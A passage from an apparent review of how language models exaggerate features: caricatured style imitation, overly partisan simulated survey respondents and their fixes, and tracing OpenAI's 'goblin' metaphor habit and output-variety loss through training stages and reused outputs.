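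*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tests how well models imitate everyday authors. A model receives a few samples of someone's writing and a summary of a new text, then has to write that text in the person's style, with no description of that style. The study concludes that models still struggle to do this. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), which examines imitations of Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama, cites O'Sullivan's (2025) finding that models' creative writing forms tight clusters, separate from the more varied writing of people. This suggests that models have strong habits of their own, which could remain when they imitate someone else.

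O'Sullivan's measure, Burrows' Delta, can't show whether an imitation exaggerates. For each common word, it calculates how many standard deviations each text's usage is from the average, then it averages the absolute differences between the two texts. Suppose a novelist uses "and" one standard deviation more often than other writers. An imitation at two standard deviations and one at zero are equally far from her by this measure, but their exaggeration ratios are 2 and 0. Keeping the sign of each difference would distinguish the two imitations.

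Some readers notice something like caricature. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), a writer who asked for the style of Rupert Everett called the result a "shallow campy weird facsimile", though this is one person's impression of one imitation. A model has probably been trained on reviews and parodies of a famous writer as well as the writer's own work, but for an unknown writer it has only the samples in the prompt. If other people's exaggerated accounts cause caricature, it should be more common in imitations of famous writers, which researchers could test.

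### Editing the persona

The simplest correction is to remove the statements that seem to cause the excess. Michailidis and colleagues first removed the love and hate lists, then the statements of the person's party and, last, of how they voted. Every version kept the respondent's ideology, demographics and most important political issues. Removing the lists brought the gap in feelings towards the parties down to the ANES level, and removing the other statements took it lower.

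The same edits affected other answers differently. Agents with full personas attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. Removing the lists did not change this, and the pattern weakened only after the statement of party was also removed. With all three layers removed, 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow a member of the other party online. In an earlier study of real Twitter users, the figures were 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives.

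Michailidis and colleagues also placed 500 agents on a simulated social network, where they could repost messages and follow one another. Agents with full personas formed almost no ties across party lines. Republican agents approached the real rate once their personas no longer included the lists and the party statement. Democratic agents did so only after the statement of their vote was removed too, and by then the gap in party feeling was already too small. No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks. The benchmarks came from state legislators and from people who followed politicians, and both groups are probably more partisan than ordinary users.

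Michailidis and colleagues suggest an explanation based on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to the respondent. A survey records an opinion on every question, including those the respondent barely cares about, and the persona turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. A mild preference for one party then affects the persona's every choice of whom to follow. Salience in this sense is different from being conspicuous, distinctive or easy to learn. The study did not measure how much each issue mattered to its respondents.

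If political statements dominate because there are so many of them, adding other statements might dilute them. Michailidis and colleagues added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest, but political polarisation didn't change. One added sentence is a weak test of whether a fuller description would help. However, when the researchers removed political statements, the agents divided more over soccer, which fits the idea that the remaining statements then have more influence.

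Removing all political information from the personas in Bisbee and colleagues' study made their ratings of parties and ideological groups much less accurate. Bisbee and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt, but the exaggeration persisted in every later version except one written in the first person ("I am" instead of "You are"). They suggest that asking a model to pretend to be someone else produces exaggerated hostility, as it does with people. The first-person version still had other faults, some of which also appeared in the original answers.

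Kang and colleagues replaced the list of characteristics with a long life story. A base model answered open-ended interview questions about childhood, work and beliefs, with its earlier answers included in each prompt, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or contained irrelevant text. They generated about 40,000 stories, averaging 2,500 tokens, and matched them to survey respondents by demographics and party. Longer stories brought the distribution of survey answers closer to the human distribution, and rejecting inconsistent interview answers reduced the remaining distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

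Longer life stories mostly corrected the base models for showing too little partisanship. They raised Llama-3.1 70B's hostility gap from 14% of the human level to 63%. They also reduced Qwen2-72B's excess misperception, though it remained more than twice the human level. Life stories therefore don't just add or remove a fixed amount of partisanship, but most of the evidence comes from models that start out too mild.

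### Noise and lasting differences

Several common corrections make simulated people less uniform by making their answers more random. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.25 among people and 0.5 among personas. Adding random noise until it makes up half the variation in the personas' answers lowers their correlation to 0.25, which matches people. But it also makes the personas less consistent. When they answer the same question twice, the correlation between their first and second answers falls from 1 to 0.5, while most real people give similar answers a week or two later.

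Bang and colleagues measured both properties after adjusting each method's answers so that the overall proportions within each party matched those in a separate sample of real people. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B. The correlation error is the distance between the simulated and real correlations among answers. Reliability is how consistently a persona answers the same question twice, divided by the consistency of real respondents who retook the CEK survey after ten days.

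| Method | Correlation error | Reliability relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Plain persona | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Reweighting the personas | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to give diverse answers | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Life story | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Life story, made consistent | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Stable individual differences | 1.68 | 0.95 |

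Raising the temperature, instructing the model to be diverse and giving personas a life story all lowered the correlation error, but they also lowered reliability. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for simulated respondents with the usual corrections. Making the life-story personas consistent restored their reliability but raised their correlation error to 2.29. Reweighting, which counts some personas more than others, barely changed anything, and it can't add kinds of people the model never simulates.

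The last row is Bang and colleagues' own method, which gives each persona lasting differences from other members of its party. It assigns a level of political engagement, a set of priorities among six broad values, and positions on particular issues relative to the party line. A Republican persona might be noticeably more liberal than other Republicans on crime and slightly more conservative on taxes. Less engaged personas depart from the party line more often, as less engaged real voters do.

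The method then makes each persona consistent by lowering the temperature to 0.15, which turns a 60/40 split into 94/6. This is reasonable for a single person, because people seldom choose their opinions anew each time. The population's variety comes from differences between the personas. Placebo details about hobbies and routines did worse than these political differences, with a correlation error of 2.10. This is consistent with the failure of the soccer statements.

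At 90% of human reliability, the method had a lower correlation error than every alternative in all six combinations of open model and survey, although a second sample of real people was still closer. It also cut the effect of news-style texts on Qwen's personas from 0.64 standard deviations to between 0.39 and 0.48, which is still roughly four to five times the effect on real people. The gains were mixed with GPT-6.1-Sol. Gemma's personas changed sides in only 0.4% of cases, which made them more stable than people. The method alone doesn't remove the excess gap between parties. That takes the adjustment to real survey results, so researchers still need such results for the questions they want to simulate.

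Fine-tuning on real respondents' answers replaces the model's assumptions about a group with data from it. In Skobelev and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models gave answers in proportions close to the human ones on questions they had trained on. But fine-tuning may not correct how opinions correlate with each other. Bang and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues (2026) in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

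One possible reason is that training on separate questions shows the model only how common each answer is. If half of a group supports a carbon tax and half supports higher military spending, the proportions would be the same whether these were the same people or opposite halves. Including a respondent's other answers in each training prompt would show the model which opinions tend to go together.

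## Tracing an exaggerated feature to its source and checking the repair

A correction works only if it acts on the stage that causes the excess. Developers can't fix a faulty reward by writing new example answers, or a badly chosen temperature by changing the reward. They can locate the cause by measuring the same feature in the target, the training data, the model after it has learned from demonstrations, the model after preference optimisation, and the answers users receive.

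### A trace for bulleted lists

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company wants its assistant to use bulleted lists as often as its own experts do. It collects 1,000 answers to the same kinds of question at each of the five points and counts lists the same way each time. It samples both versions of the model at a temperature of 1, so that the sampling settings can affect only the last measurement.

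| Where the company measures | Answers with a list | Log-odds | Change | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ordinary answers (the target) | 20% | −1.39 | – | – |
| Example answers in the training data | 22% | −1.27 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Model after demonstrations | 24% | −1.15 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Model after preference optimisation | 55% | 0.20 | 1.35 | 72% |
| Answers as users receive them | 62% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 15% |

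The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the rate. They suit this purpose because a reward for lists multiplies the odds, so it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting rate. Preference optimisation adds 1.35 of the 1.88 total rise in log-odds, or 72%. Percentage points give nearly the same share here (31 of 42 points, or 74%), but they can mislead when a feature is rare. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the first is ten times as large in log-odds.

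With 1,000 answers at each point, chance alone could explain the first two changes, but not the last two. The final rise from 55% to 62% could come from a lower temperature, from an instruction that the company adds to every conversation, or from picking the best of several drafts. Undoing these one at a time would show which caused the rise.

The large rise during preference optimisation also has several possible causes. If raters prefer lists in 65% of pairs and the reward model predicts this correctly, an optimisation strength of about 2.2 is enough to produce the rise. If the reward model wrongly predicts 80%, a strength of about 1 is enough. The company would have to compare the reward model with the raters to find out which happened. It could then repeat the preference stage with a reward that ignores lists. If the rate then stays near 24%, the reward for lists was the cause.

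Outsiders can rarely do this, because they need a copy of the model from every stage. They can with Olmo, a family of open models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows sycophancy in Olmo 3 from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) to the later stages. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly follows models' expressed values through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

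### Which stage reduces variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied the same approach to variety. The researchers studied versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Two of these, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Think's example answers came from two other models, which wrote out their reasoning, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the average changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

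| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety occurred in supervised fine-tuning. For Instruct, the source of the loss depends on which model is used as the baseline. Its supervised stage started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, so variety rose during that stage, from 38% of the original level to 62%. DPO then removed more than a third of the remaining variety.

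So neither stage is always the source. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost its variety early because its two teachers wrote such similar answers, which fits the argument that a faithful copy of narrow examples is itself narrow. They can't fully isolate the examples' effect, because the two versions also had different starting points and different preference pairs. Jang and colleagues found that in OLMo 2, the previous generation, the later stages moved the model further from requested distributions than supervised fine-tuning did.

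These losses are relative to the base model, which may have been more varied than people are. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83.4% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. Models trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved 50–61% of a set of school maths problems, while Think solved 93%.

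### The creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of tracing a single feature in a commercial assistant. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI was checking the model for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

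After a 175% rise, the word appears 2.75 times as often as before but could still be very rare. The comparison is between models, so it shows that the habit grew but not how often a human writer would use the word. OpenAI counted these words because somebody had noticed them, so the figures don't show whether less noticeable words increased just as much. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, offers some independent support for the rise, quoting the chatbot-comparison site LMArena as finding the same pattern in its own traffic.

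After GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, was instructed to be an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

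OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is plausible, but the concentration alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The instructions call for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about games or fantasy. Giving the model the same questions with and without the instructions would rule out differences between users as the explanation.

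The company next examined reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same task several times and rewards determine which answers become more probable. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

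This figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was or how many individual answers benefited. If the reward neither favoured nor penalised creatures, roughly half the datasets would show an advantage for them. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour, and a fair coin would land heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI singled out this reward after seeing the results.

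However, answers that mention goblins may also be more playful overall. Changing "little goblin" to "little glitch" in the same answer and scoring both versions would show whether the reward depends on the word or on the general style. OpenAI reports no such test. It also reports no comparison between creature words and less noticeable words that are equally typical of playful writing, which would show whether conspicuous words in particular received higher rewards.

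A reward for one personality doesn't explain why the words also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without them. For rare words, equal proportions mean nearly equal changes in log-odds, so training seems to have boosted the words by a similar amount in both conditions.

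OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. This is reasonable because the company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But anything else in training that encouraged creature words everywhere would produce the same pattern. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

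The last part of the explanation is the reuse of outputs. Some answers that earn a high reward for playfulness mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. If developers then use its answers for supervised fine-tuning of the next model, that model learns the habit from the start. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

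GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. That is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality's instructions. It doesn't show that reused answers were responsible, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from the reward's. The account also describes OpenAI's own training, and outsiders can't inspect the reward or the data.

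### How reused outputs compound an excess

Training on a model's own outputs pushes a feature in a particular direction only if something selects which outputs to keep. Suppose people use lists in 20% of answers, and each new model accurately copies a selection of the previous model's answers. If the selection multiplies the odds of a list by 1.5 each time, the rate rises to 27% in the first generation, 36% in the second and 66% in the fifth. It eventually approaches 100%, although no single increase looks large.

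Adding fresh human answers in every generation limits the rise. If they make up a share f of the training data, then

new rate = f × human rate + (1 − f) × 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p)

where p is the previous model's rate. The table shows where the rate eventually settles for lists and for a rare word that people use in 0.1% of answers.

| Fresh human answers | Lists (human rate 20%) | Rare word (human rate 0.1%) |
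|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77% | 70% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 50% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 22% | 0.11% |

With this amount of selection, the word stays rare only if fresh answers make up more than a third of the data. Even then, some excess remains as long as selection continues. If the developers stop selecting for lists and use half fresh data, the excess halves each generation, so a rate of 55% falls to 38%, then 29%, then 24%.

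*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data that follow a bell curve. In each generation, a model fits a curve to its training data and draws new samples from that curve. If the new samples replace the old data, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If developers keep the data from every generation, the variance settles close to its original value. With 200 samples per generation, the paper's formula for this second case gives 99.2% of the original variance.

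Selection removes this protection. When developers keep only the samples nearest to some preferred point, the average moves to that point and the spread shrinks to zero, even if they never discard old data. After 99 further generations, the original data make up only 1% of the pool. The proof assumes a single preferred point and a starting distribution reasonably close to it. Qiao and colleagues note that the same mathematics covers selection by human preference, such as choosing the best of several answers.

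They also tested selection on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced four times as many images as needed, and the researchers kept those closest to the average of some real reference images. When the reference contained only aeroplanes, the images rapidly became less varied.

In another test, the reference images covered the classes unevenly. After ten rounds, the generated images scored 0.35 for how much of the real variety they covered, compared with 0.48 when images were chosen at random. References that combined information from several holders of real data raised the score to 0.57 or 0.58. But biased selection did better than random selection on photographs of faces, where choosing the images closest to the average scored 0.46, compared with 0.28 for choosing at random. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to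 the strong common structure of faces.

Human data that cover the whole target therefore help both as training examples and as the standard for selecting synthetic ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output, typically appears within a few generations when each round includes too little fresh real data. The share of real data needed depends on how strongly selection favours the exaggerated feature.

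*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. That result concerns overall performance, so it doesn't mean that 0.1% would exaggerate a particular feature. The survey also notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures.

An experiment on reuse also needs a control, because repeated training can change a model even without synthetic data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias, includes a control in which a model trains repeatedly on human data. In the synthetic-data condition, each generation writes a new set of biographies, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them.

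### Checking a repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the words out of training data. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

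A fall in the overall count doesn't prove that such changes have repaired the model. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the personality, but they would have dropped even if the model's habits hadn't changed. If the personality produced two thirds of all mentions and its users switched to the default, the total would fall by about two thirds. Repeating the original trace on the same prompts would show whether the model had changed.

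Developers should also test new prompts, including the kinds of conversation where the feature used to appear. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports trying several short prompts on GPT-5.5, ten times each. The model answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked about fantasy and adventure. The article took this as evidence against preference training as the cause, but OpenAI soon attributed the feature to a reward.

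Naming an animal is a different task from choosing a metaphor. Zero mentions in ten answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. A reader of the post who had asked the same model for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other reply. Developers would need about 47,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of mentions from 0.1% to 0.05%. That is practical when a program only has to count a word.

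Fixing one feature can change others. If training still rewards playful metaphors, removing goblins from the training data may only lead the model to use another creature instead. OpenAI also found raccoons and pigeons, which shows why a check should include related words. The check should also cover a list, made beforehand, of features the repair was not meant to affect, such as humour, length and the use of examples.

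For the same reason, measuring variety takes more than one score. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who checked only the wording would have thought the stories had become more varied.

A repair should bring the feature to the target's rate, which is seldom zero. In the bulleted-list example, removing the whole effect of preference optimisation would lower the log-odds from 0.49 to −0.86 and leave lists in about 30% of answers. That is still above the experts' 20%, so the company would also have to change its sampling settings or instructions. If it banned lists instead, the rate might fall to 2%, and the assistant would use lists less often than the experts do. The Codex instruction risks a similar overcorrection, because it allows mentions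 of creatures when they are relevant but rules out the occasional creature metaphor that a human programmer might use.

Developers should test task quality separately, because an attempted repair can lower it. Karouzos and colleagues tried to restore Think's variety by stopping it from writing out its reasoning before it answered. Variety stayed almost the same on nearly every task, but accuracy fell by 18% on school maths problems and by 32% on one set of programming problems. Average scores can also hide damage to a minority of tasks, so developers should include tasks where the feature is useful. For lists, these might be recipes and installation instructions, where readers need separate steps.

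The final check is whether the feature returns in the next model. An added instruction doesn't change what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban on mentioning creatures. If developers collect answers produced without the instruction, the creature words can re-enter the training data. Fine-tuning on enough fresh target data can also correct an inherited habit, as Skobelev and colleagues showed for variety.

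To catch the habit early if it returns, developers can rerun the original prompts and word counts after every training stage of each new model. They can also train small models with only the reward removed, only the data filtered, or both, to learn which prevents the habit. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, whose training began too early to benefit from the diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether changing the reward and the data kept the creatures out of later models.
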